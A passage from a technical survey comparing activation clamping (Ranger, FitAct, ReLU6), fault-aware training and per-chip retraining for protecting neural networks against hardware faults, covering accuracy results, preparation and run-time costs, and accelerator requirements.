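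Shifting can deal with a sign bit that is stuck at 0, which makes every number positive. Adding a constant c to each activation makes them all positive anyway, and the effect on the sum is easy to remove:

Σ (a_r + c) × w_r = Σ a_r × w_r + c × Σ w_r

The last term depends only on c and the weights, so the software can calculate it in advance and subtract it.

Scaling is less useful for the lower exponent bits. The lowest one changes each time a number doubles, so activations that differ by more than a factor of two can't all match a stuck value. But scaling works well for the top exponent bit, which is the most dangerous one.

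Another technique handles a stuck sign bit in a weight register by reordering the rows. A column's sum stays the same if two weights swap rows and their activations swap with them. If the sign bit in row 1 is stuck at 1, which means negative, the software can move a negative weight into that row. Unlike pruning with SalvageDNN's mapping, this keeps every weight.

The same study also retrains networks, but it simulates the actual fault during training instead of setting the affected weights to zero. The gradient passes through the faulty computation, so the network can learn to use whatever the defective element still does correctly. When the stuck bit has a low place value, this should preserve more of the network than pruning does. If the fault produces very large values, bypassing the element is probably safer.

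### Training a small correction for each chip

Retraining can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small correction beside them. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for RRAM-based In-Memory Computing using DoRA*, use this approach for resistive memory, where the stored weights drift over time. Rewriting the memory is slow and wears it out, so they keep the correction in ordinary on-chip memory. For inputs X and stored weights W, the corrected layer computes

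Y = M ∘ (XW + XAB)

where A and B are two narrow matrices and M multiplies each output by its own trained factor. If W is 512 × 512 and A and B have a width of 4, the correction has 4,608 parameters, or 1.8% as many as W.

Training adjusts one layer at a time until the layer's outputs resemble those of a drift-free copy of the network, so it needs very few images and no labels. In simulations with 20% drift, training on a single image raised the accuracy of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 from 45.05% to 58.44%, compared with 65.6% before the drift. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ten images restored accuracy to 69.53%, compared with 75.73% originally, with a correction equal in size to 2.34% of the network's parameters.

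Drift makes every weight slightly wrong, while a defective processing element removes some weights. The correction could replace those weights if it ran on healthy hardware. In the 4 × 4 example, the four missing weights lie in two rows and two columns of the weight matrix, so A and B can reproduce them exactly with a width of 2. Repairing thousands of scattered defects exactly would generally require much wider matrices, which would remove most of the savings.

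*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) trains similar small matrices to compensate for the errors of analog chips that run language models. Retraining the whole model would require memory for the gradients of all its weights, which is a serious obstacle on a small device. *STAR* (2026) tries to avoid the fault map as well. It proposes a repair mechanism for resistive hardware that doesn't require knowing which cells are defective. The mechanism is inspired by astrocytes, brain cells that regulate the connections between neurons.

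## What happens when the two approaches are compared or combined on the same network?

Activation restriction and fault-aware training can complement each other because restriction limits the size of an error and training prepares the network for the error that remains. However, few studies test both on the same network with the same faults.

### Adding one protection at a time

Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, combined the two approaches in ResNet44, a 44-layer image classifier. They replaced ReLU with ReLU6, which computes min(max(0, x), 6), and injected faults during training. They also moved each activation function from after the normalisation step to before it. They trained every version from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels.

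The injected faults imitate patterns seen in GPUs during neutron-beam experiments and circuit simulations. A single GPU fault often corrupts a whole line or block of a convolution's output, because many threads share the same scheduler or memory. In each training step, the software picks one layer and corrupts blocks of its output for 75% of the images. The largest possible error grows from epoch to epoch. With 50,000 training images and 100 epochs, this makes 3.75 million injections.

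Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), from the same group, explain some of these choices in a longer study, *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*. Corrupting every image prevented training from converging, and corrupting single values didn't make the network more reliable. Training on blocks alone worked as well as training on a mixture of single values, lines and blocks.

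The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each version lost when every test image suffered a fault.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 18.20 | 16.38 |
| ReLU6 | 10.60 | 13.55 |
| ReLU6 and fault-aware training | 9.35 | 11.76 |
| ReLU6 and new layer order | 7.73 | 10.48 |
| All three changes | 5.92 | 7.46 |

ReLU6 alone removed 42% of the loss on CIFAR-10 and 17% on CIFAR-100. Fault-aware training then gained only 1.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.79 on CIFAR-100 with the usual layer order, but 1.81 and 3.02 points with the new order.

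The 2022 paper tested the new order only with fault-aware training, so Cavagnero and colleagues attributed the improvement to more effective training. The fourth row, which the 2025 study added, suggests that more effective training explains only a small part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, the new order gained 2.87 points without fault-aware training and 3.43 points with it, so only about half a point depends on combining the two. On CIFAR-100, 1.2 points do. The results are averages over five rounds of fault injection rather than over repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

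This is still one of the fairest comparisons available, because all versions trained for the same number of epochs and faced the same kinds of fault. But no version combined fault-aware training with ordinary ReLU, so the experiment doesn't show how well fault-aware training works without bounded activations.

### Why normalisation can interfere with training

During training, batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a feature map's values across the batch and divides by their standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of the mean and standard deviation, which the finished network uses instead of calculating them from each batch. Faults injected during training can distort these averages.

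Suppose half the values in a feature map are 0 and half are 2, and a fault then sets 1% of them to 100:

| Values entering normalisation | Mean | Standard deviation | 0 becomes | 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1% of values at 100 | 1.99 | 9.90 | −0.20 | 0.001 |
| The same, but limited to 6 first | 1.05 | 1.11 | −0.94 | 0.85 |

In the second row, the fault shrinks the difference between the healthy values to a tenth of normal. Part of this distortion enters the running averages, so the trained network may use unsuitable averages even on fault-free images. Placing ReLU6 before normalisation avoids most of the problem, as the last row shows.

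### Results from simulated faults and a neutron beam

Cavagnero and colleagues also injected faults into individual GPU instructions. On CIFAR-10, the three changes together reduced the share of faults that caused a wrong label from about 37.5% to 3.7%. These figures probably come from the harsher of their two tests, which replaced the results of all 32 threads in a group with random values. Single bit flips caused almost no wrong labels in the protected network. On CIFAR-100, the improvement in the harsher test was smaller, a factor of 3.2.

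The total number of faults that altered the output scores barely changed. The protected network's scores were still slightly wrong, but the correct label kept the highest score more often.

The protection had little effect on fault-free accuracy, which fell from 69.53% to 69.48% on CIFAR-100 and, in the 2025 study, from 92.23% to 91.31% on CIFAR-10. When faults are rare, the larger loss may still outweigh the benefit of protection. If protection cuts the chance that a fault causes a wrong label from 37.5% to 3.7%, the CIFAR-10 network makes fewer mistakes overall only when faults strike more than about one image in 37. Cavagnero and colleagues cite a natural rate of one error every three or four years per GPU. Protection is more worthwhile where a sudden wrong answer is much more dangerous than an ordinary misclassification, or where radiation is intense.

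Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues added a filter for NaN, which ReLU6 doesn't remove, and tested a wider mixture of instruction faults. Wrong labels fell from 10.65% to 0.10% of injections on CIFAR-10, a factor of 106, and from 10.53% to 1.80% on CIFAR-100. With 2,000 injections per version, 0.10% is only two wrong labels, so the true factor could easily be a few times smaller than 106.

They then exposed two real GPUs to a neutron beam for a total of 50 hours, equivalent to about 570,000 years of natural radiation. The improvement was much smaller:

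| GPU | How many times fewer wrong labels with protection |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Quadro P2000 | 3.5 |
| Nvidia RTX A2000, ECC off | 1.19 |
| Nvidia RTX A2000, ECC on | 2.7 |

The beam can hit any part of the GPU core, including circuits that the simulated faults didn't cover. The NaN filter also increased register use by 16.4%, which gave the neutrons more targets. On the RTX A2000 without ECC, the protected network had about 35% more errors that left the label unchanged than the ordinary network. The beam tests compared only the complete design with an ordinary network, so they can't show whether restriction or training contributed more.

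The 2025 study also compares its design with published results for other methods, but the numbers measure different things. It lists coverage of 93.22% for the protected network and 98.96% for Ranger. The 93.22% matches how much rarer wrong labels were than harmless errors on the RTX A2000. Compared with the unprotected network, the protection reduced wrong labels on that GPU by only 63%. Ranger's figure comes from simulated single bit flips.

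### How much a bounded activation function does by itself

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, studied attackers who deliberately flip bits in a network's parameters. They counted a parameter as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits lowered the network's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. Replacing ReLU with ReLU6 reduced the share of vulnerable parameters in AlexNet from 47% to 3%. Replacing ReLU with PReLU, which also lets negative values through, raised the share in a small network for classifying digits from 50% to 99%.

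These percentages apply when an attacker flips the worst bit of a parameter, usually the top exponent bit. If only that one bit out of 32 is dangerous, a random bit flip in AlexNet does serious harm about 1.5% of the time without ReLU6 and 0.1% with it.

Hong and colleagues note that such defences often require training the network from scratch. A network trained with ReLU6 learns to work within its limit of 6, but one trained with ordinary ReLU may rely on activations of 20 or 50, and inserting ReLU6 afterwards would reduce them all to 6. Ranger and FitAct avoid this problem by fitting their bounds to the trained network.

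The type of fault also matters. A faulty weight causes errors before the next activation function, which can then limit them. Chen and colleagues instead injected faults into computed values, some of them after the activation function. This may be why replacing ReLU with tanh helped much less in their tests.

*Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) compares a ReLU network with two networks that use bounded activation functions, sigmoid and hard sigmoid. All three store their parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers. The table gives the average error rate after a flip in a parameter's top exponent bit, and the share of parameters between 1 and 2 in magnitude, which this flip turns into NaN.

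| Activation function | Error rate | Parameters that become NaN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 35.45% | 8.12% | 27.33 points |
| Sigmoid | 17.85% | 14.48% | 3.37 points |
| Hard sigmoid | 15.02% | 11.42% | 3.60 points |

In the bounded networks, NaN values caused nearly all the errors. The bound limited most of the other large values, but these networks had more parameters in the range that produces NaN. A bounded activation function therefore works best with a separate NaN check, like the one Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues added.

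Ordinary dropout was a poor substitute for bounding activations. In Hong and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of vulnerable parameters from 50.2% to 49.4% in the digit classifier and from 46.8% to 40.5% in a CIFAR-10 network. Zahid and colleagues got better results by dropping whole channels, but their activations had at most four bits, so a faulty channel couldn't produce a huge number. Dropout prepares a network for missing information, which helps little when one enormous value overwhelms the others.

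### Ranger and fault-aware training on LeNet

*Robust Neural Networks* (Morais, 2021), a master's thesis from the University of Coimbra, comes closest to a direct test of Ranger against fault-aware training. It compares Ranger, dropout, changes in the number of neurons, and "stimulated dropout", a form of fault-aware training that flips random bits in neuron outputs during training. The tests used LeNet and a larger variant on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10.

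Morais ran each network on a processor and flipped bits in the processor's registers while it classified the test images. Each experiment covered 64 bits in each of 27 registers, with five flips per bit. A bit counted as causing silent corruption if at least one of its five flips lowered the measured accuracy.

Stimulated dropout with 20% of neurons affected reduced the rate of silent corruption on all four datasets, by between 39% on MNIST and 68% on Fashion-MNIST. Affecting 50% of neurons was worse, and on MNIST the rate was 84% higher than with 20% affected. Training with this method was so slow that Morais used it only on the smaller network in the fault tests.

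Ranger's results were less consistent. On MNIST, it reduced silent corruption in every network tested, by 69% in the larger one. On images of clothing and traffic signs, it helped the larger network but made the smaller one worse. On CIFAR-10, it increased the rate of silent corruption by 3 to 22%. The thesis's abstract calls Ranger's improvement consistent, but the detailed results don't support this. On MNIST, combining Ranger with ordinary dropout was no better than using Ranger alone. Morais didn't test Ranger with stimulated dropout.

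There are several reasons not to treat this as a clear win for training:

- The stimulated-dropout networks ran on an older version of PyTorch, the software library that executes them. A different version may use the processor's registers differently, which could change the error rate without any protection.
- A processor register can hold a memory address or a loop counter instead of an activation. Ranger has no direct way to correct such values.
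- Doubling and halving the number of neurons both increased silent corruption, by about 70 to 90% in the smaller network. If opposite changes have such similar effects, the rate may vary a lot for reasons unrelated to fault tolerance.
- The version of Ranger in the thesis made the networks run faster, although it adds operations. This suggests that the programs differed in other ways too.

### Newer comparisons on 8-bit networks

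In an 8-bit network, the number format already limits the activations. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports a test of Ranger on six integer-only convolutional networks. In 91% of their activation layers, Ranger's bounds were the limits of the 8-bit range, so Ranger almost never detected a wrong activation. A flip in a high bit of a bias pushed a whole channel to one of these limits, and clamping did not change those values.

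Ma and Bloom found that Ranger barely helped small 8-bit networks that predict a number, and this extends their finding to image classifiers. Their study also compares Ranger with other protections on the same networks with the same weight faults. One of these protections is a simplified version of the ResNet44 design, with ReLU6 and fault-aware training. The table gives the median extra prediction error across six datasets, where 1 is the error without protection.

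| Protection | 0.01 to 1% of bits flipped | 0.01 to 100% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ReLU6 and fault-aware training | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| ECC | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Ma and Bloom's method | 0.76 | 0.72 |

ECC was clearly the best when few bits were wrong, but it lost its advantage when many bits flipped together. ReLU6 with fault-aware training did somewhat better than Ranger over the full range of fault rates. At low fault rates its results were unreliable, and on two of the six datasets it did worse than no protection. The comparison can't separate the effect of ReLU6 from that of fault-aware training.

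Ma and Bloom's own method combines training with a repair step at run time. It approximates each row of weights or activations with up to 32 wave patterns, and replaces any value that differs sharply from this approximation with an estimate based on the values that appear correct. A penalty during training pushes correct values towards these patterns, so that faulty ones stand out. The method used more computation in training than the unprotected network did, because each training step runs the data through the network four times.

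Switching on the repair while holding the trained weights fixed reduced the extra error by an average of 23.4%. The full method reduced it by 13.7% compared with fault-aware training alone. The average extra error rose to 1.83 times that of an unprotected network when Ma and Bloom retrained the networks without the penalty on the weights and left the repair on, probably because the repair was replacing correct values that didn't fit the patterns. Unlike Ranger, the repair can't protect a network that hasn't been specially trained for it.

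## What does each approach cost before deployment and during use?

Activation restriction takes little preparation but adds some computation to every run of the network. Fault-aware training takes longer to prepare but usually adds no computation during use. Chip-specific retraining also has to be repeated for every defective chip, which can turn a few hours of work into months.

### Preparing one network

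| Method | Data it requires | Repeated for |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger | A sample of the training inputs, without labels | Each network |
| FT-ClipAct | Part of the validation set, with labels | Each network |
| FitAct | The training set, with labels | Each network |
| Training with random faults | The training set, with labels | Each network |
| Chip-specific retraining | The training set, with labels, and a fault map | Each network on each defective chip |

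Access to training data can determine which approach is possible. Hoang and colleagues give the example of a company that buys a trained network for its own hardware, while the seller keeps the training data because it is valuable. The company can't retrain the network, but it can tune FT-ClipAct with a small set of labelled images.

Ranger takes little time to prepare. Chen and colleagues took about an hour to profile VGG16, the largest of their eight networks, on ImageNet. A script running on a laptop then inserted the clamps in 46 seconds on average. VGG16 took 320 seconds, and the other seven networks took between 1 and 22. The script copies the network's operations whenever it adds a clamp, because TensorFlow, the software they used, doesn't allow changes to existing operations. This is probably why a large network takes so much longer.

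FT-ClipAct's search runs the network many more times than Ranger's profiling does, because each round tests four thresholds for one layer at several fault rates. If an engineer tunes 13 layers of VGG-16, with five rounds per layer, six fault rates and ten random fault patterns per rate, the search needs 13 × 5 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 15,600 accuracy measurements. If each measurement uses 1,000 images, the network processes 15.6 million images, 84 times as many as in Ranger's profiling, although CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than ImageNet's. Reusing earlier scores would save 40% of this work, because only two of the four thresholds are new in each round after the first.

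Training FitAct's bounds on CIFAR-10 took Ghavami and colleagues 21 minutes for ResNet50, 4 for VGG16 and 1 for AlexNet. Ordinary training of the same networks had taken 340, 60 and 17 minutes, so the bounds added less than 7% to each network's training time.

Training with random faults takes longer. Cavagnero and colleagues trained ResNet44 for 100 epochs in about 50 minutes without injected faults and 70 minutes with them. The 70-minute figure depends on a very fast fault injector. Simulating one fault in the GPU's individual instructions takes minutes. Even at one minute each, their 3.75 million injections would take about seven years, so they used that simulation only for testing.

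Ranger and this kind of training both target transient faults, so we can compare how much time they add before deployment on the same network. Hanif and Shafique measured about 150 minutes for one epoch of VGG16 on ImageNet in their work on eFAT. At that speed, 100 epochs take 250 hours. If injected faults lengthen training by 40%, as they did for ResNet44, they add 100 hours, compared with one hour for Ranger's profiling. A company that has already trained its network without faults would need all 350 hours to retrain it from scratch.

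Profiling is much slower for large language models. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report profiling times of 4.7 to 217.5 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Suitable data may also be unavailable, because user prompts vary so much. When they protected a model with bounds from other datasets, the share of correct answers fell by 1.09 to 1.81% with no fault present. The exact loss is uncertain, because the test they describe has only 50 questions and one answer is 2% of the total. But even a 1% loss would outweigh the benefit of protection, because unsuitable bounds affect every question, whereas faults are rare and an unprotected model gives a wrong answer in only roughly 1 to 3% of cases with a single-bit fault.

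FT2 requires no profiling. It records the range of activations while the model produces its first token (a word or part of a word) and uses that range to set the bounds for the rest of the answer. This adds 3.42% to the running time on average.

### Retraining many chips

Ranger's profiling is for transient faults and chip-specific retraining is for permanent ones, so a manufacturer may need both and can't simply choose the one that costs less.

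For one network, the total retraining time is

chips × epochs per chip × time per epoch

The time per epoch varies widely. On a machine with one RTX 3080 GPU, Hanif and Shafique measured 13.9 seconds for VGG11 on CIFAR-10, compared with 150 minutes for VGG16 on ImageNet. Total retraining time also depends on the number of epochs. Zhang and colleagues needed up to an hour to retrain AlexNet for 25 epochs. With a quarter of the processing elements defective, accuracy was only slightly lower after 5 epochs than after 25, so they could stop after 12 minutes.

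| Network and dataset | Time per epoch | Epochs per chip | Total for 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 13.9 seconds | 1 | 3.9 hours |
| AlexNet, PASCAL VOC2007 | 2.4 minutes | 5 | 200 hours |
| AlexNet, PASCAL VOC2007 | 2.4 minutes | 25 | 1,000 hours |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 150 minutes | 1 | 2,500 hours |

The last total, 2,500 hours, equals 104 days on one GPU. More GPUs would shorten the wait but not the total computing time. At its rated power of 320 watts, an RTX 3080 would use 800 kilowatt-hours in that time, not counting the rest of the computer. Each new version of the network would have to be retrained for every chip. By comparison, SalvageDNN's two-minute rearrangement of VGG11 would take about 33 hours for 1,000 chips, but it loses some accuracy.

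#### Choosing the number of epochs for each chip

If every chip gets the same number of epochs, chips with few defects get more training than they need, and the worst chips may still miss the accuracy target. *Reduce*, a 2023 framework, sets the amount separately for each chip:

1. Choose a target accuracy.
2. Simulate random defects at several fault rates, where the fault rate is the share of processing elements that are defective. At each rate, retrain the network and record how many epochs it needs to reach the target.
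3. Repeat each measurement five times with different defects and keep the largest number of epochs.
4. For each real chip, read off the number of epochs at its fault rate, interpolating between the two nearest measurements.
5. Retrain the network with that chip's fault map for that many epochs.

For example, if the network needs 2 epochs at a fault rate of 10% and 4 at 15%, a chip with 12% defective elements gets 2.8 epochs, rounded to 3. Two chips with the same fault rate can need different amounts of retraining, depending on where their defects are, so Step 3 keeps the largest number. Using the average would leave some chips undertrained.

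In a simulation of 100 defective chips running VGG11, with a target of 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, this method brought more chips to the target with less training than retraining each for a fixed number of epochs. However, the measurements in steps 2 and 3 require 50 retraining runs for ten fault rates with five repeats each, before work on the first real chip begins. These runs add little to the total training for 10,000 chips but a lot for 100. A lower accuracy target reduces the retraining needed across all chips, and those with few defects may then need none.

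#### Merging fault maps

eFAT uses the same kind of measurements but also looks for chips that can share one retrained network. The shared network has to avoid every element that is defective in either chip. If chips A and B have fault rates p_A and p_B, the merged map has the rate

p_merged = p_A + p_B − p_both

where p_both is the share of elements that are defective in both chips. The formula subtracts it because the sum of the first two terms counts those elements twice. If the defects are independent, p_both = p_A × p_B. Two chips with fault rates of 10% then have a merged rate of 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.19, or 19%.

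Merging saves work only if

E(p_merged) < E(p_A) + E(p_B)

where E(p) is the number of epochs needed at fault rate p. Hanif and Shafique found that this number usually rises exponentially with the fault rate. Suppose it is 2 epochs at 10% and doubles with every further 5 percentage points. Retraining the two chips separately takes 4 epochs, while the merged map at 19% needs about 7. Merging pays only if the merged rate is below 15%, which means that more than half of each chip's defects must be in the same places. With independent defects, only a tenth of them are.

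Such a large overlap is unlikely unless the manufacturing process tends to cause defects in the same places on every chip. Merging can also help without a large overlap when both chips have very few defects. If each chip has a fault rate of 1%, the merged rate is about 2%, and one epoch may be enough at either rate. If so, retraining one shared network takes half as much work as retraining a separate network for each chip.

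eFAT therefore starts with the chips that have the fewest defects. It compares each fault map with a limited number of randomly chosen others, picks the partner that gives the lowest merged rate, and merges the two only if the measurements predict a saving. The merged map can later merge with others. For 100 simulated chips with fault rates around 10%, eFAT produced better results with less training than retraining every chip for a fixed number of epochs. An older method that paired the chips at random did worse than retraining them individually. Each chip in a pair gives up healthy elements that happen to be defective in its partner, so a poor match makes the task harder for both.

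### Validating the changed network

Cano-Páez and colleagues point out that fault-aware training requires new validation as well as new training. A company that adds this protection to a network that has already passed its tests must validate it again before deployment, because the weights change.

Chip-specific retraining makes this problem worse because it can produce 1,000 different networks for 1,000 chips. Measuring their accuracy takes little computation compared with retraining them. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, about 4% as many as its training set, and the network only has to classify them. But two networks with equal accuracy can fail on different images, so carefully studying one network's rare failures teaches us little about another's. eFAT also reduces the validation work, because chips that share a network need only one validation.

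Ranger needs much less new testing. When every activation stays within its bounds, the protected network computes exactly the same answer as the original. An engineer can log which test inputs trigger a clamp and examine only those. For VGG16, that is 5 of 50,000 images. The engineer must still recheck the program's running time. FT-ClipAct and FitAct need a full accuracy test because their tighter bounds change correct activations more often.

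### Time, memory and energy during use

Chen and colleagues counted 0.53% more operations on average with Ranger, from 0.097% more in VGG16 to 1.583% more in SqueezeNet. The increase is small because clamping an activation takes only two comparisons, while computing one in VGG16's last convolutional layers takes 4,608 multiplications (a 3 × 3 filter across 512 channels). SqueezeNet's increase is larger because many of its filters are 1 × 1 and need less arithmetic per activation.

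The measured running time rose from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds on average, or about 2.4%, which is more than the operation count would suggest. A clamp that runs as a separate step has to read every activation from memory and write it back, and an operation count doesn't include this. For the object detector that needs 25.5 milliseconds per frame, a 2.4% slowdown would add 0.6 milliseconds, bringing the total to about 26.1, well within the 33 milliseconds available to a self-driving car. The extra memory is negligible. Ranger stores two bounds for each of VGG16's 13 activation layers, or 26 numbers, while the network itself takes up more than 500 megabytes.

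FitAct is slower because it computes an exponential for every activation and stores a bound for every neuron. Ghavami and colleagues measured 4.5 to 11.1% more running time and 0.6 to 5.4% more memory. ResNet50 had the highest overhead in both.

Duplicating the computation adds far more overhead. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026), a design study for a neural-network accelerator, reports slowdowns of 20 to 132% for full duplication and an average of 3.55% for its own fault detector. The table compares these overheads with those of the other protections. The figures for ECC, triplication and run-time repair come from Ma and Bloom, who calculated them instead of timing a real system.

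| Protection | Extra time or computation | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger | 2.4% more time | Negligible |
| FitAct | 4.5 to 11.1% more time | 0.6 to 5.4% |
| ReLU6 with fault-aware training | About none | None |
| Chip-specific retraining | None | None |
| ECC with 8 extra bits per 64 | About none | 12.5% |
| Ma and Bloom's run-time repair | 100 to 150% more operations | No permanent increase |
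| Full duplication | 20 to 132% more time | Not reported |
| Triplication | 200% more operations | 200% |

The cost of run-time repair depends on how often the system repairs the weights. For a layer with N inputs and N outputs, the computation relative to an unprotected layer is

1 + 4k/N + 4k/(Q × n)

where k is the number of wave patterns, n is the number of inputs processed together, and the system repairs the weights once every Q runs. The second term is the cost of repairing the activations and the third is the cost of repairing the weights. With N = 128 and k = 32, repairing the activations takes as much computation as the layer itself. If the system also repairs the weights on every run and processes one input at a time, the total is 1 + 1 + 128 = 130 times the original computation. Repairing the weights every 256 runs brings this down to 2.5 times.

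Ma and Bloom didn't test that schedule with faults that build up between repairs, so 256 runs may be too long an interval in strong radiation. Their method also increased the prediction error when there were no faults, by a median of 0.3% across the six datasets and by 11.8% on the worst one.

Protection inside the memory can add almost no running time. Ko and colleagues simulated an Nvidia V100 GPU with RangeGuard, which adds one clock cycle to each memory read. Across 11 programs, instructions completed per cycle fell by 0.008% on average and by less than 0.05% in the worst case. GPUs can run other work while waiting for memory, which hides most of the delay.

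Energy figures are scarcer. Chen and colleagues treat the operation count as a guide to both energy and time, but the count leaves out the energy needed to move data. *BARE-AI* (2026) directly estimates the energy use of a different kind of protection, a small monitoring network that checks for signs of deliberate bit-flip attacks. Adding this network increased energy use by about 3% and running time by 10.21%.

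Ranger's 2.4% slowdown takes up about 210 hours a year on each GPU that runs a network constantly. That is more than twice the estimated 100 extra hours for training VGG16 with injected faults, which are needed only once. The slowdown doesn't matter on a car's computer that still finishes each frame early, because the computer would otherwise be idle for that time. On busy hardware, an accelerator that applies the bound as part of its activation function could avoid most of the slowdown.

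## What has to change in the accelerator?

Most activation restriction and most fault-aware training can run on an unchanged accelerator. Ranger adds ordinary operations to the network, and training with random faults changes only the weights. But pruning for a defective chip needs an extra circuit in every processing element, and RangeGuard needs a new memory controller. Even methods that change only software usually assume that some of the hardware is already protected.

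### Clamps added in software

Chen and colleagues built Ranger from two standard TensorFlow operations, minimum and maximum, so any chip that supports these operations can run the protected network. PyTorch, another software library, can clamp values with a single operation, but Geissler and colleagues needed three to set values to zero. Two mark the values above and below the bounds, and the third replaces them. Zeroing is therefore probably slower than clamping in PyTorch, although the arithmetic is just as simple.

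Intel's version of Ranger is an experimental OpenVINO feature called RangeSupervision. According to OpenVINO's *Protecting Deep Learning Model through Range Supervision*, it adds a clamp after seven kinds of activation function, including ReLU, GELU and tanh. The original Ranger also clamps after pooling, reshaping and concatenation. RangeSupervision targets flipped bits in a network's parameters, which clamping handles less well than faults in activations.

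By default, RangeSupervision sets its bounds from only 300 images. If new images resemble those 300, each has a 1 in 301 chance of producing the largest value yet in a given layer. In a network with 13 activation layers, up to 4.3% of images would trigger a clamp without a fault. The same calculation for Ranger's 186,056 profiling images gives at most 3.5 in 50,000, close to the 5 that Chen and colleagues counted. Clamping a correct value usually does little harm, but a larger sample is still safer.

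Intel no longer supports RangeSupervision in its original form, which was part of the Post-training Optimization Tool discontinued with OpenVINO 2024.0. OpenVINO's *Legacy Features and Components* lists the Neural Network Compression Framework as a replacement with the same functionality, but doesn't mention range supervision. Developers starting a new project should therefore plan to add their own clamps.

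### Fused operations and fixed activation functions

Many accelerators fuse a convolution with the activation function and pooling that follow it, computing all three in one pass and writing only the final result to memory. Software can't insert a clamp inside that pass. An engineer can either switch off fusion, which adds slow memory traffic, or clamp the final result. Chen and colleagues measured Ranger's 2.4% slowdown on GPUs, so that figure may not apply to an accelerator that depends on fusion.

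With max-pooling, a clamp at the end works just as well, because

min(max(a, b), T) = max(min(a, T), min(b, T))

for any two activations a and b and any bound T. With average-pooling, the position matters. Suppose the four values in a group should all be 2, but a fault changes one to 1026, and the bound is 10. Clamping before pooling gives (2 + 2 + 2 + 10) / 4 = 4. Clamping afterwards lowers the average from 258 to 10, which leaves an error of 8 instead of 2.

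Some accelerators support only a few fixed activation functions, such as ReLU6. Its limit of 6 is far too low for many trained networks. The bounds that Geissler and colleagues measured on ImageNet ranged from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50, from 20 to 360 in VGG-16 and from 65 to 170 in AlexNet. One solution is to train the network with ReLU6 from the start. Another is to rescale an existing ReLU network, using the fact that

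min(max(0, 6z/T), 6) = (6/T) × min(max(0, z), T)

where z is the input to the activation function. If a layer's bound is 60, the software divides its weights and biases by 10 and multiplies the next layer's weights by 10. ReLU6 then acts as a clamp at 60 without any extra operation. In a residual block, the two paths must use the same scale before the hardware adds them.

An 8-bit accelerator may already contain a suitable clamp. In the accelerator that Jonckers and colleagues simulated, a rounding stage clips every sum to the 8-bit range, and a lookup table then applies the activation function. If the scale makes 127 represent the layer's bound, the rounding stage limits values as Ranger does. If software can rewrite the table, it could instead zero these values by changing the entry for 127 to zero, but this would also zero correct sums that reached the limit.

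FitAct is much harder to build into such hardware because every neuron has its own bound. VGG16's first layer has only 1,728 weights, which it reuses across the whole image, but it has 65,536 neurons when the image is 32 × 32. The accelerator would have to fetch a bound for each of them instead of keeping a single bound in a register. Ghavami and colleagues describe a version with a hard cut-off, which would replace FitAct's exponential with simple comparisons, but they didn't use it when they measured running time.

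The stored bounds also need protection, because a bit flip that lowers a bound can silence a healthy neuron on every image until the system reloads the bound.

### Training with random faults on unchanged hardware

Training with random faults requires no change to the accelerator, because the software simulates the faults only during training. Cavagnero and colleagues ran their protected network on ordinary Titan V GPUs. They chose ReLU6 partly because it replaces ReLU, whereas Ranger adds extra steps.

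They still needed detailed knowledge of the hardware, because their simulated errors imitated those measured on GPUs. An engineer using a different accelerator would need similar measurements, or would have to guess which groups of values fail together.

Ma and Bloom designed their training and repair method for unmodified commercial processors, such as those used in small satellites, which typically have no ECC memory. The processor converts the stored 8-bit weights to floating point before using them, and the software repairs this working copy. The software calculates the wave patterns from a formula when needed, so they take up no permanent memory that radiation could corrupt. The stored weights stay damaged unless the system writes the repaired values back or reloads a clean copy.

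### Bypassing a defective processing element

Chip-specific pruning sends each column's sum around defective elements through a bypass circuit. Loading a zero weight isn't enough, for reasons that depend on where the stuck bit is:

| Location of the stuck bit | What goes wrong with a zero weight | Does bypassing the element help? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight register | The register may hold a number other than zero | Yes |
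| Adder | The sum from the rows above still passes through it | Yes |
| Link to the element below | The link corrupts the sum on its way down | Only if the bypass has its own link |
| Link to the element on the right | Elements further right receive a wrong activation | No |

If bit 6 of an 8-bit weight register is stuck at 1, for example, writing 0 stores 64. An activation of 3 then adds 192 to the column's sum. Zhang and colleagues say their bypass adds about 9% to the area, but they don't say whether that is relative to one processing element or the whole array. The increase would be a smaller share of the whole chip, which also contains memories and control circuits.

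The bypass adds 9% to the area of every chip, even one with no defects. In a 256 × 256 array, the same area could hold about 23 spare columns. Replacing defective columns with spares would keep the results exact, but there would not be enough spares for 24 defects in different columns. With the bypass, the simpler networks that Zhang and colleagues tested lost almost no accuracy with thousands of defective elements.

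#### Avoiding the extra circuit

Software can also avoid defective elements on existing hardware. *Yield Loss Reduction and Test of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) describes a method that needs no bypass circuit and removes no weights. It stops using each column that contains a seriously defective element, which requires

N × F × S

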